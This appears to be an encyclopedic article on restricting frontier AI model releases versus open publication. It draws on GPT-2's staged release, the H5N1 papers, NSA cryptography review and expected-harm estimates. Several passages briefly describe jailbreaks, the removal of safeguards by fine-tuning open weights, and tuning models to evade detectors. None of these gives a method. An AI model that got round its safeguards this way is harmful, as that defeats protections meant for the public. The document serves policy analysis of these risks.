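# Restricting the Release of Frontier AI Models by Their Expected Consequences, Compared with Open Publication

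## What it means to release a model, and why open publication was the norm

Restricted release means making an artificial intelligence (AI) model, or its most dangerous abilities, available only to chosen users. It departs from the older norm of open publication, under which AI researchers made their results, code and often trained models public for anyone to check and reuse. Since 2025, and especially since April 2026, developers have delayed, limited or withdrawn several frontier models, meaning the most capable of their time. They were concerned about what people might do with the models in hacking, biology and other dangerous fields, and about what the models might do by themselves.

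An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends mostly on its weights, the numbers it learned in training. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 experts, puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Copying the finished weights costs almost nothing, and anyone who has them can run the model on their own machines, alter it and pass it on. Much of the argument over release follows from this difference in cost.

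### What a developer can release

A developer can release each of these separately: the paper describing a model, the training details (settings and logs), the code, the training data, the weights, access to the model through an interface, and samples of its output. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) gave the first systematic account of these choices. It groups the parts by their use to outsiders: the model itself, the material that helps people judge its risks (training data, test results, documentation), and the material that helps them build a copy (the technical paper, code, training settings). The groups overlap because the training data is also needed to rebuild a model exactly.

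Solaiman also places systems on a scale from fully closed to fully open, according to how each developer first released its system.

| Level | What outsiders get | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, or an announcement and some chosen samples | Gopher (DeepMind) |
| Staged | Access that widens step by step | GPT-2 (OpenAI) |
| Hosted | An app or web page that runs on the developer's servers | Midjourney |
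| Programming interface (API) | A way for other software to send the model requests, sometimes with the option of further training | GPT-3 (OpenAI) |
| Downloadable | The weights, but not every other part | OPT-175B (Meta) |
| Fully open | Weights, data, code and documentation | BLOOM (BigScience) |

The scale mixes separate questions. Hosting, interfaces and downloads are technical forms of access. Staged release is a timetable, and it can end in any of those forms; GPT-2's ended with a free download. Who gets access is another choice, which Solaiman calls gating. A developer can open the same interface to every customer or only to people it has vetted. Under general release, the usual commercial arrangement, any customer can use the model while the developer keeps the weights. Under restricted release, only chosen users can. Some developers combine the two in an arrangement called trusted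 access, selling a model to everyone with certain abilities blocked and unlocking those abilities for vetted people.

The main distinction for risk is whether a developer keeps a model's weights or releases them. A developer that keeps them can still update its filters, monitor use, revoke a customer's access or shut the system down. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) points out that none of this is possible after a fully open release. These measures and the refusals that developers train into the model are its safeguards, and they are far from reliable. A jailbreak gets a model to do what its safeguards are meant to block, and Bengio and colleagues describe one crowd-sourcing effort that collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. But when the developer of a hosted model learns of a jailbreak, it can roll out a fix to all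 users at once.

A developer can't enforce safeguards on an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, or fully withdraw it. Users can remove the safeguards by training the model a little further on harmful examples. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can take a model down, which stops casual users, but Bengio and colleagues note that a motivated person can still find a stored or reposted copy. Gating downloads doesn't help much either, because researchers share files. Solaiman gives the example of Stable Diffusion, an image generator that Stability AI opened in hosted form in 2022, planning to release the weights later. The weights leaked 12 days after the hosted release.

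### Open publication before 2019

Machine learning researchers pushed for free access to their field's papers long before many of them worried about dangerous models. In 2001, the editorial board of the subscription journal *Machine Learning* resigned and set up a free rival, the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, according to Retraction Watch's *Thousands boycott new Nature journal about machine learning* (2018). By 2018, nearly all the field's main conferences charged neither readers nor authors for papers.

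By 15 May 2018, about 3,000 people, mostly academic computer scientists, had signed a petition promising not to submit to, review for or edit *Nature Machine Intelligence*, a subscription journal that Springer Nature planned to start in January 2019. *Why are AI Researchers Boycotting a New Nature Journal—and Shunning Others?* (Price, 2018) excerpts the *Science* report that gave this count. The signatories objected to journals that charge authors as well as those that charge readers. Thomas Dietterich, who publicised the petition, said it was meant to lower barriers for scientists with few resources. According to Retraction Watch, the journal replied that it respected the signatories' position and could coexist with open outlets.

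The boycott was about papers. Researchers shared code less consistently, even at companies known for sharing it. Bostrom (2017), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, described researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu as regularly presenting their latest work at conferences and posting it on preprint servers, which make papers public before any journal has reviewed them. They released code with only some of these papers. All four companies had, however, given away the software platforms that other people use to build models, and the newly founded OpenAI had put openness into its name. In Solaiman's timeline of generative systems from 2018 to 2022, open release of trained models also prevailed until GPT-2.

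People gave several good reasons for publishing openly. Another group can replicate a result far more easily with the code in hand, and can then build on it without repeating the work. Algorithms and software are also non-rival goods, meaning one person's use leaves just as much for everyone else, so free copies spread the benefit at almost no cost. With open weights, a small team can adapt a model it could never have afforded to train, for example to work in a minority language or to process medical notes that must not leave the building. Having more outsiders examine a model also makes it more likely that somebody finds the flaws, though Bengio and colleagues note that this isn't guaranteed. Solaiman records that Meta withdrew a public demonstration of its Galactica language model within three days of releasing it, after members of the public pointed to risks such as disinformation. Many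 researchers also disliked the alternative, in which a few rich companies decide what the technology does and who may study it.

Companies also had selfish reasons to publish. Bostrom observes that researchers like to publish because it builds their reputation with peers and future employers, so a laboratory that wanted the best young people had to let them. A firm that does open research also stays able to absorb other people's ideas, and it may own a business, such as consulting, that becomes more valuable when the software is free. Because the norm depended partly on these interests and not only on a belief in open science, it was always likely to weaken once a company had more to lose by publishing than by keeping quiet.

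### Bostrom's short-term gains and long-term risks

Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, wrote the paper because he knew of no academic work that directly addressed whether openness in AI was good for the world. He thinks almost any increase in openness is desirable in the near term, since it spreads existing techniques through the economy, but the gain would be small because so much was already public. Over a somewhat longer period, the effect is less clear. If firms can't profit from their discoveries, they may invest less in making them, and Bostrom finds the economic literature inconclusive on how much this matters.

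The long-term argument concerns AI that matches or far exceeds human ability. Bostrom asks how openness would affect two problems: getting such systems to do what their designers intend (the control problem) and getting the people who hold them to use them for the common good (the political problem). If everyone has the same algorithms, or even the same source code, developers differ only in their computing power and data, and the race between them tightens. Suppose the safety work on an advanced system takes six months after everything else is finished. A developer with a long lead can wait, but one with close rivals would lose its lead by waiting. With enough developers, at least one will probably go ahead without the safety work. Safety methods that reduce performance raise the same problem. If the safe version runs a hundred times slower, only a developer with a long lead can choose it.

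However, openness makes it less likely that a small group captures the benefits of advanced AI. Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, argued in 2015 that the best defence against misuse was to let as many people as possible have AI. Bostrom accepts that openness would disperse power but doubts that this would be safe. He gives the example of a microorganism that is cheap to engineer and ruinously expensive to defend against. The more independent actors who can make it, the more likely one of them is to eventually release it, by accident or on purpose. He also sees a safety benefit in openness, because developers can fool themselves more easily about whether a system is safe than about whether it works, and outsiders can correct them.

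Bostrom judges each kind of openness separately. Sharing safety techniques looks plainly good, and so, generally, does being open about goals and governance. Openness about capabilities helps society prepare but may intensify the race. The effect of publishing science and source code depends largely on timing, since anything published decades before the critical moment will have spread by then anyway. A laboratory could therefore publish freely early on and restrict publication later. Bostrom objects that openness a developer can reverse does not commit it to sharing the eventual benefits, and that commitment was one of the main reasons for wanting openness.

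Bostrom calls his analysis tentative, and it rests on argument rather than measurement. It deals mostly with races between developers and less with misuse by outsiders, the main worry behind the restrictions of 2025 and 2026. He grants that publishing code for autonomous weapons would be a bad idea, but says that basic AI research can't usually be divided up by application. That was reasonable for papers about learning algorithms, but a trained model is easier to divide this way, because a developer can test it for a particular dangerous ability and try to block that ability while selling the rest.

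### Benchmark scores and expected consequences

To decide what to block, a developer has to know what would happen if it didn't. Benchmark scores are a poor substitute for this knowledge, though they are the easiest figures to get. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that anyone can use to compare models.

Suppose two models, X and Y, each solve 60 out of 100 test problems that involve finding and exploiting software flaws. X gives its solutions as terse notes that only a skilled hacker could turn into an attack on a real company. Y carries out the attack itself in response to a one-line request. Y therefore gives far more people the means to do harm, even though both models have the same score.

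A simple expression shows where the difference comes in:

expected harm = N × p × D − S

Here N is the number of people able and willing to act, p is the chance that an attempt succeeds, D is the damage from a success, and S is the harm that defenders prevent by using the model. For simplicity, each person makes one attempt. Suppose 100 people could and would attack somebody with X, 5% of them succeed, and each success does $200,000 of damage, for a total of $1 million. If defenders use X to find and repair flaws that would have caused $3 million of damage, releasing it reduces net harm by $2 million.

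Releasing Y to everyone raises N to 10,000. Many of the new users are clumsy, so p falls to 2%, but their attacks still cost $40 million. Even if defenders prevent $10 million of harm, the release does $30 million of net harm. Suppose instead that the developer gives Y only to vetted defenders. Perhaps 20 people get through the vetting and misuse it, at an expected cost of $80,000, and S drops to $6 million because most defenders don't have access. The release then does about $5.9 million of net good, but it gives up $4 million of protection that general release would have provided, and the people left off the list bear that loss.

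The numbers are invented, but researchers build real estimates in much the same way. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) calculates an expected yearly loss from the number of attackers, the attacks each makes in a year, the chance of success and the damage. Its baseline assumes that attackers make little or no use of AI, because harm that would have happened anyway shouldn't count against a model. A model's uplift is how much it increases a person's chance of completing a harmful task. The paper uses the word more broadly and separates three forms of uplift: a higher chance of success (a change in p), more attacks, and the ability to hit larger and better-defended victims, which raises D.

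*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) does something close to the last step of the example, taking a fixed level of ability, that of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and estimating which release conditions would bring a model at that level under a statutory threshold of $1 billion. It estimates that, for the most sophisticated kinds of intrusion, the attempts AI adds succeed less often than attempts without AI, because AI draws in less skilled people and most of them fail. Total harm can still rise because there are more attempts.

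A benchmark measures part of p. Most serious attacks take several steps, and if the steps are independent, the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. Four steps at 80% give about 41%. If the chance at one step falls to 5%, the total is under 3%, even with the other three still at 80%. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a biosecurity benchmark for AI agents, applies this reasoning in one of its design principles, which is that tasks are most informative when they match the individual steps on a path to harm, so that the results together give some information about the whole path.

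Even a complete set of such tasks measures the model under test conditions, while p describes a person using it in the real world. An uplift study comes closer to measuring p by comparing people who have the model with people who have, for instance, only the internet. Where no such study exists, somebody has to guess. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) makes the guess explicit. It asks experts what a given score implies for each factor in the risk, then runs simulations that carry their uncertainty through to the total. The procedure is sensible, but the step from score to consequence still depends on judgement. Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" for the underlying problem that benchmark results alone don't reliably predict usefulness or risk in the real world.

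No benchmark measures N. It depends on people's intentions, on the safeguards, and on access, which *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes from release. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was free to download, but running it locally took at least $200,000 worth of processors. People with hardly any computer skills can use a closed model through a chat window. So an open-weight model may at first reach fewer people than a closed one. But this barrier shrinks as users rent computing power or switch to smaller versions trained to imitate the large model, some of which run on a personal computer.

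The test doesn't measure D or S either, since they depend on who gets attacked and how quickly the defenders move. A zero-day, for example, is a software flaw unknown to those who could fix it, so no patch exists. A model that can find zero-days is useful to both attackers and defenders. According to Bengio and colleagues, Google's Big Sleep, an AI agent that looks for zero-days, reportedly foiled an attempt to exploit one in 2025. If the attackers had found that flaw with the same tool and struck before anyone could patch it, they would have done real damage, but Big Sleep's score on a test of finding flaws would have been the same.

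## Two precedents outside AI: the bird flu papers and public cryptography

Long before AI developers began restricting their models, biologists and cryptographers had to estimate the harm a publication might do. In both fields, officials tried to hold back results that researchers would normally have published, but the main results came out anyway.

### The bird flu papers

H5N1 is a strain of bird flu that rarely infects people but has killed about half of those with confirmed infections. It doesn't pass easily from person to person, and until 2011 nobody knew whether it could spread through the air between mammals. Two groups funded by the US National Institutes of Health set out to learn this, one led by Ron Fouchier at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and the other by Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin. Each group produced an altered H5N1 virus that spread through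 the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for humans. Fouchier announced his group's result at a conference in Malta in September 2011 and sent a paper to *Science*. Kawaoka sent one to *Nature*.

The conclusion was worth publishing as a warning, since such a virus might also arise naturally, but the methods were more worrying. In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an expert committee that advises the US government, unanimously recommended that the journals print the general findings and leave out the details that would let somebody repeat the experiments. In an article reprinted in the National Academies' *Official Statements* (2013), its members called this advice unprecedented in the life sciences and judged that the potential harm of full publication was unusually large and exceeded the benefits. The board had no legal authority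 over what the journals published (Epstein, 2025, *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*).

In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues agreed to a 60-day halt to experiments that would make H5N1 spread more easily among mammals. The halt eventually lasted a year. It applied to new work and did not settle what to do with the two finished papers.

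Laboratories that watch for dangerous mutations in wild viruses had good reason to want the omitted methods, so the US government said it would set up a secure way to share them. It never got one working. Ken Berns, a board member, said in *One Study, Two Paths* (2012) that no good international mechanism existed for getting the details to the people who needed them, and that no agency was willing to take on the job. In February 2012 a meeting at the World Health Organization in Geneva called for full publication.

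The NSABB met again on 29 and 30 March to consider revised versions. According to the NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), members voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's paper in full. They voted 12 to 6 for publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's once some scientific points had been clarified. After seeing new data, the majority no longer thought the viruses appeared to be both highly lethal and able to spread through the air. They also thought that knowing the mutations could improve surveillance, and that withholding them might damage the international cooperation that flu preparedness depends on. The six dissenters thought Fouchier's viruses looked as dangerous as the original strain. They doubted that anyone could use the mutation data soon, because surveillance was too poor to catch a new strain before it spread.

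Michael Osterholm, a flu expert on the board, complained in a letter that the presentations at the March meeting had been "one-sided", CTV News reported. The board heard how much the data would help surveillance but was not briefed on how well surveillance worked. His objection is fair, because the main claimed benefit depended on how well surveillance worked. The majority's view of the risk had better support than its view of the benefit. Enemark (2017), in *Influenza Virus Research and EU Export Regulations*, points out that none of the ferrets that caught Fouchier's altered virus through the air died, although virologists disagreed about how it would behave in people.

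*Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May 2012, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June. The board changed its mind partly because the evidence had changed and partly, on Berns's account, because nobody could make redaction work, so publication does not prove that the first recommendation was wrong. Even in March, the majority and the minority agreed there was a critical need for a way to share sensitive findings with selected people.

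US rules issued in March 2012 then moved the decision to an earlier stage by requiring funding agencies to review proposals for certain experiments on 15 dangerous pathogens and toxins before the work began. By the time a reviewer sees a finished manuscript, the result exists and other people may already know about it, as with Fouchier's talk in Malta. Epstein notes that these rules and their successors, up to the 2024 version, applied only to government-funded research.

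### The Dutch export licence

The Dutch government had no equivalent of the NSABB. It had given Fouchier's laboratory a safety permit, but the Dutch Ministry of Health, Welfare and Sport (2012) told parliament in *Vogelpestcrisis (Aviaire influenza)* that the permit assessment hadn't considered whether publishing the results was desirable. Officials turned to a 2009 European Union regulation on exports of "dual-use" items, which have both civil and military uses. According to Van der Bruggen (2015), in *Gain-of-Function Debate*, they saw an export licence as the only instrument available.

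The regulation covers highly pathogenic bird flu viruses and the technical information needed to produce them. The government therefore considered sending a manuscript to a journal in the United States an export. In April 2012, when *Science* was about to publish the paper, it told Fouchier to apply for a licence. According to Enemark, this was the first time a researcher in Europe had needed an export licence to submit a manuscript to an international journal. The maximum penalty for going ahead without one was six years in prison or a fine of €78,000. Fouchier applied under protest and received the licence on 27 April.

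Erasmus then went to court over the principle. It argued that Fouchier's paper was exempt from the regulation both as basic research and as information already in the public domain. A district court rejected both arguments in September 2013. According to CIDRAP News' *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings* (2013), the court held that making the virus airborne was a practical goal, and that scientists can't decide whether their own work is basic. Fouchier objected that hundreds of papers a year on the listed pathogens would now need licences.

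In mid-2015 an appeal court in Amsterdam annulled the ruling without settling the question. Fouchier had applied for a licence and received it, so there was no damage to remedy, and the lower court should not have taken the case. Van der Bruggen, a Dutch specialist in biosecurity policy, wrote in *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (Arms Control Law, 2015) that most people involved thought researchers still had to apply. Anyone who objected would have to sue before applying. Van der Bruggen also noted that a paper in a Dutch journal might formally need no licence, even though people around the world could read it within minutes.

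Enemark mainly objects that the regulation gave the government only two choices, to censor the paper or to allow full publication. Enemark proposes a licence to send the complete findings to a list of named scientists, and concedes that this would do less for the authors' careers. The proposal closely resembles trusted access to an AI model, except that any scientist on the list could forward the paper.

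### Cryptography and the National Security Agency

Until the mid-1970s, the US government had a near monopoly on advanced cryptography, the science of making and breaking codes. The National Security Agency (NSA) used it to read foreign communications and protect American ones. In 1976, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford published the ideas behind modern public cryptography, which they had worked out without classified material. The NSA feared that foreign governments would start using codes it couldn't break.

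In July 1977, Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, which had published Hellman's papers and was about to hold a conference on cryptography. He warned that publishing and presenting such work might break arms export laws. Journalists at *Science* found out that Meyer worked for the NSA. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) reports that the agency's director, Bobby Inman, denied any attempt to suppress research, and that a Senate committee found Meyer had acted alone.

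Stanford's lawyer concluded that Hellman could legally publish, but couldn't rule out prosecution. In Corrigan-Gibbs's (2014) history of the dispute, Hellman recalls being told that the university would pay for his defence but couldn't go to jail for him. That October, Hellman presented two graduate students' work for them because a long court case would have been harder on them than on him. The government took no action.

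It had more power over inventors who applied for patents. In 1978 the Patent Office ordered George Davida of the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee to keep an encryption device secret or face a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. It withdrew the order that June, after protests. Inman also sought a law to restrict cryptographic research, but an internal NSA history calls the bill "dead on arrival".

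The remaining option was voluntary review. A study group formed by the American Council on Education designed a system in which authors would send manuscripts to the NSA and a journal at the same time. The agency would promptly return each one with any requests for changes, cuts or delay, and as much explanation as it could give. An author who disagreed could go to a committee with two members chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. Authors and publishers did not have to take part, and those who did could still refuse to comply.

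By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers and found security implications in only two, both of which it settled to the satisfaction of everyone involved. Davida, the one dissenter in the study group, feared that a voluntary system would be a first step towards a compulsory one. The NSA worried instead that a single "blockbuster" paper would slip through and do serious damage. Wallerstein doubted that the system would work in other sciences, because cryptography had only a few dozen researchers, who published fewer than 100 papers a year, and the reviewing agency understood the subject thoroughly. These conditions didn't last even in cryptography. Inman told Corrigan-Gibbs that the system ran for a decade and then "fell apart" as the uses of cryptography multiplied.

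The NSA had more lasting influence over the products people used. In the 1970s it pressed IBM to shorten the key in the Data Encryption Standard, a cipher for banks and businesses, from 64 bits to 48. They settled on 56. Each bit removed halves the number of possible keys, so an attacker trying every key had 1/256 as many to try as with 64 bits. Anyone could still read the research, but users of the standard had less protection than they might have had.

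Inman later said that strong encryption had spread more slowly than expected and had damaged intelligence gathering less than the NSA had feared. In hindsight, he would have wanted it to reach American companies sooner, to protect their secrets from theft. The agency had estimated the harm to its own work with some care, but it was slow to notice the benefit to defenders, which Hellman and the other Stanford researchers had to point out.

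### Source code as speech

By the early 1990s the dispute had moved from papers to programs. The US government classed encryption software as a munition, so Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, had to register as an arms dealer and get an export licence before putting an encryption program online. He sued. In April 1996 Marilyn Hall Patel, a federal district judge in northern California, ruled that source code, the version of a program that people write and read, is speech under the First Amendment even though computers can also run it.

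In 1999 a panel of the federal appeals court upheld Bernstein's challenge by two votes to one. It found that the licensing rules were an unlawful prior restraint, meaning that they required people to get the government's permission before speaking. The court then withdrew the opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules before that happened. In April 2000 a different appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects source code, but added that judges should consider what the code does when they weigh the government's reasons for regulating it. Export law therefore remained a possible means of control, and the US government used it on AI models in June 2026.

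### When publication helps defenders

The central question in both disputes was whether attackers or defenders would gain more from the information. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) sets out the factors that determine which side gains more.

How much publication helps attackers depends on whether they would have discovered the knowledge themselves or learned it from one another anyway, and whether they can use it. Publication therefore most helps people with enough skill to apply a result but not enough to find it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of skill the "Goldilocks zone". Its position depends on what a researcher releases. A paper's central insight mainly helps other experts, while finished code helps the less skilled, and weights help people who can't afford to train a model.

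Shevlane and Dafoe ask researchers to choose the policy they would want their whole field to follow. They exclude researchers' common argument that somebody else will publish the same result soon, because every group could use it to justify publishing.

Defenders gain if they didn't already know about the problem, if publication gets more people working on it, if a good fix exists and if the fix can spread easily. Software flaws usually meet these conditions, which is why computer security has an established custom called coordinated disclosure. A researcher who finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately, allows a fixed period for a patch, and then publishes. The initial secrecy avoids alerting attackers while users have no protection. The deadline keeps the maker from ignoring the report, and publication prompts users to update and helps other programmers avoid the same mistake. One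 researcher whom Shevlane and Dafoe interviewed said the delay is often only about a month.

The custom works less well where fixes are slow or don't exist. In 2003 a computer security researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key to one of its doors. The only complete remedy was to replace the lock system, and locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible. For some viruses, nobody has managed to make a vaccine. In nuclear engineering, publication helps attackers even more relative to defenders, because a design for a uranium centrifuge doesn't help anyone build a bomb shelter.

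Shevlane and Dafoe expected AI to be more like these harder cases than like software flaws. Because AI can imitate people, its misuse often exploits social habits, which are hard to change. In their example, criminals used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone. People recognise one another by voice, and a software update can't change that habit. Detection is only a partial solution, because attackers can train their systems to evade a detector, and screening calls for fake voices would mean monitoring ordinary conversations and tolerating false alarms. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will make misuse worse on balance in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security. They leave out the scientific and economic benefits of openness, so this isn't a complete case against publishing.

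The argument fits impersonation and propaganda better than hacking, which became a larger concern later. People can patch the software that a model attacks. However, coordinated disclosure assumes that flaws turn up slowly enough for makers to fix them. If a model finds 600 flaws in a widely used program whose maintainers can fix 50 a month, the fixes take a year, and until then anyone else with the same model can find the remaining flaws. A researcher can wait for a patch before publishing a flaw, but a developer that releases the model lets others find flaws that nobody has reported yet.

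### What a running model changes

The NSABB and the Dutch government dealt with manuscripts, and the NSA and the export authorities with papers and source code. Someone who wants to misuse a written method still has to make it work. Enemark cites research by Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on biological weapons, which found that success also depends on how a group organises and manages its work, and that this is hard to pass on. A capable model can supply some of the missing skill by explaining why a step failed or adapting a method to different equipment, and when it runs as an agent it can carry out some of the steps itself. In Shevlane and Dafoe's terms, this extends the Goldilocks zone to people with less ability.

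A hosted model is also much easier to share selectively than a text. To let a flu laboratory use Fouchier's methods, somebody had to send them to the laboratory and trust it not to pass them on. Customers of a hosted model never hold the weights, so they can't pass the model on. The NSABB couldn't find an agency to manage access for a few scientists, whereas AI companies already manage it for millions of paying users and only need to decide whom to admit. A developer that publishes the weights loses this control, much as a journal does when it prints a paper.

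The speech rulings apply less easily to AI models. Judges protected source code because programmers read it and use it to exchange ideas. Nobody reads billions of weights for that purpose, and a company that only sells access to a model on its own servers doesn't publish the weights. *Bernstein* therefore leaves it unclear whether government restrictions on such a service would restrict speech.

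## GPT-2 in 2019 and the retreat from open publication

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2 but declined to release the full version because people might misuse it. Hugh Zhang, an editor at the online magazine The Gradient, wrote in *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019) that no AI laboratory had previously refused to open-source its work citing safety. OpenAI's decision remains the standard precedent, and commentators often compared it with Anthropic's restriction of Claude Mythos Preview in 2026.

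OpenAI had already predicted such a change in its Charter, a statement of principles from April 2018. It expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future" and that sharing research on safety, policy and standards would become more important. In the same year, according to the programmer Simon Willison, OpenAI cut a line from its mission statement about wanting to "openly share our plans and capabilities along the way".

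### The announcement

OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. The model could continue a few opening lines for a page or more. OpenAI's researchers estimated in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that about half the samples on familiar topics such as Brexit were reasonable. They also mentioned failures, such as stories about fires burning under water.

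OpenAI listed four malicious uses of GPT-2: writing misleading news articles, impersonating people online, mass-producing abusive or fake social media posts, and mass-producing spam and phishing messages, which trick people into handing over passwords or money. It therefore withheld the full model's weights, the dataset and the training code. It published a technical paper, a much smaller model and the code for generating text with it.

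The harms OpenAI feared were conjectures. It had not set a capability threshold, which is a level of dangerous ability, defined in advance, that triggers stronger safeguards or a halt. It also hadn't tested uplift, or how much the model would help someone do harm, for instance by timing spammers with and without it. OpenAI admitted that it wasn't sure the decision was right and called it an experiment. It knew that other researchers could reproduce GPT-2, but believed that withholding the model would limit how many groups could do so at first and give the field time to discuss what to do.

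### Four sizes in nine months

In February OpenAI promised only to discuss its release strategy again in six months. In May it adopted staged release, which meant publishing progressively larger versions of the model and studying the effects of each before releasing the next. A model's size is the number of its weights, also called parameters.

| Parameters | Release date | Share of full size | Mean credibility of its news stories (1 to 10) |
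|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 14 February 2019 | 8% | Not tested |
| 355 million | May 2019 | 23% | 6.07 |
| 774 million | 20 August 2019 | 50% | 6.72 |
| 1.5 billion | 5 November 2019 | 100% | 6.91 |

When OpenAI released the 355-million-parameter version, it argued that many groups could already train something similar. This is an argument about marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what existing tools and models allow. OpenAI listed other factors, including how easily people could get coherent text out of each model size and how much demand there was for good uses. It gave no weights or cut-offs for any of these factors.

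Meanwhile, OpenAI gave four universities and research centres access to the larger versions. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) summarises the standard contract. Partners had to report every four weeks and send OpenAI any manuscript 30 days before submitting it. They also needed written approval to publish, which OpenAI could refuse only on safety grounds. Each agreement took a long time to negotiate. Solaiman and colleagues suggested vetting partners once for several models instead, and warned that adding partners made a leak more likely.

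### What OpenAI and its partners measured

Sarah Kreps of Cornell University and Miles McCain of the civic technology group Politiwatch tested whether readers believed GPT-2's news stories. In an early study, a person picked out the best samples. OpenAI's *GPT-2: 6-month follow-up* (2019) reports that 72% of one group of readers found the synthetic articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. OpenAI said such results made it more cautious about releasing models, but it published the 774-million-parameter version in the same post.

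By October, Kreps and McCain had run a second study without the human editor. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each of the three larger models, all from the first sentence of an article about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship. A program removed advertisements and other unwanted text. For each model, 200 people recruited online read one story each and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was. The researchers combined the three ratings into a score from 1 to 10.

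The 355-million-parameter model did significantly worse than the two larger models, but the difference between those two was not statistically significant. Readers often explained away mistakes when a story seemed plausible. Some suspected fake news, but none said they thought a machine had written the story.

OpenAI's *GPT-2: 1.5B release* (2019) cites the small gap between the full model and the one OpenAI had published in August as a reason to release the full model. A developer could justify releasing almost anything this way by dividing the release into enough small steps, because each version would look only slightly riskier than the last. A comparison with the tools available in February would have been more informative about the release as a whole.

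Detection was the other main subject. A simple classifier distinguished GPT-2's unrestricted output from human text with 88% accuracy for the smallest model and 74% for the largest, where guessing would have scored 50%. A better detector, built on another language model, reached about 95% on the largest. That still isn't accurate enough for a busy website. If 10,000 of a million posts are machine-written and the detector is right 95% of the time about both kinds, it catches 9,500 of the machine-written posts but also flags 49,500 that people wrote. OpenAI thought a working system would probably need 99.9% to 99.99% accuracy. At 99.9%, the detector would wrongly flag 990 posts.

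People misusing the model could also make detection harder by training it further. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism and extremism trained it on four sets of extremist writing, and it produced propaganda that mostly kept to each ideology. An existing detector caught only a small share of this propaganda. But the detector almost never mislabelled human writing, so the centre thought that even one or two flagged texts in a hundred could justify suspicion of a particular account or network.

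OpenAI also monitored public forums where people had previously organised disinformation and hate campaigns. It found some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, mostly among people with little technical understanding, which had declined by mid-May. It found no sign that anyone was writing the necessary code. Solaiman and colleagues concluded that unskilled misusers were a less immediate threat than they had thought. They conceded that monitoring forums could miss governments and sophisticated criminals, who had the most means to misuse the model and were the hardest to observe.

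None of this measured uplift. Kreps and McCain showed that readers would believe a GPT-2 story, but a propagandist could also get believable stories by hiring a writer. Solaiman and colleagues left it to future research to compare working with a model and working without one.

### The replication

Within days of the August release, two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own 1.5-billion-parameter version. *OpenGPT-2*, which they wrote with colleagues, describes how they did it with no previous experience in language modelling. They adapted the public code of Grover, a similar model from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI. To replace OpenAI's withheld dataset, they followed the description in OpenAI's paper and collected web pages that Reddit users had linked to and approved of. Google provided the computing, which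 would have cost about $50,000 at cloud prices. Their model predicted text about as well as GPT-2 on most of the tests they ran.

The day after the announcement, Howard (2019) had already estimated in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* that a copy would cost $50,000 to $100,000 and take at least a couple of months. The full-size model was unavailable to the public for about six months.

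By August 2019, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. One replicator, Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, had planned to publish but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. Such restraint is fragile because it fails if even one group publishes. If six groups each have an independent 20% chance of publishing, the chance that at least one does is 74%.

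Solaiman and colleagues accepted that secrecy could no longer work once OpenAI had described the model and released smaller versions. By November other groups had published larger language models, and OpenAI said it was finishing the staged release mainly to give the field a complete test case. In 2023, people were still downloading the students' substitute dataset nearly 500,000 times a month, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students goes viral* (2023).

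The replication therefore limited how long a developer could withhold this particular model. The limit depends on what a copy costs and how much the developer has explained. It was short for GPT-2 because many laboratories could afford $50,000 and the paper described most of the method. A model that costs hundreds of millions of dollars to train, with an unpublished method, should take longer to replicate, but the cost of matching a given level of ability falls quickly. Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, put the price of training a model of GPT-2's class at around $20.

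### What critics said, and OpenAI's answer

VentureBeat's *AI Weekly* reported that François Chollet, who created the programming library Keras, called the announcement fearmongering and a publicity stunt. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, objected that OpenAI had shown the full model to a few journalists while refusing it to academics. Headlines about a robot apocalypse followed, and outside researchers couldn't check them. EFF also pointed out that OpenAI had published a bullet-point list of risks without a rigorous assessment of any of them. EFF's complaints about procedure hold up well, whatever OpenAI's motives were.

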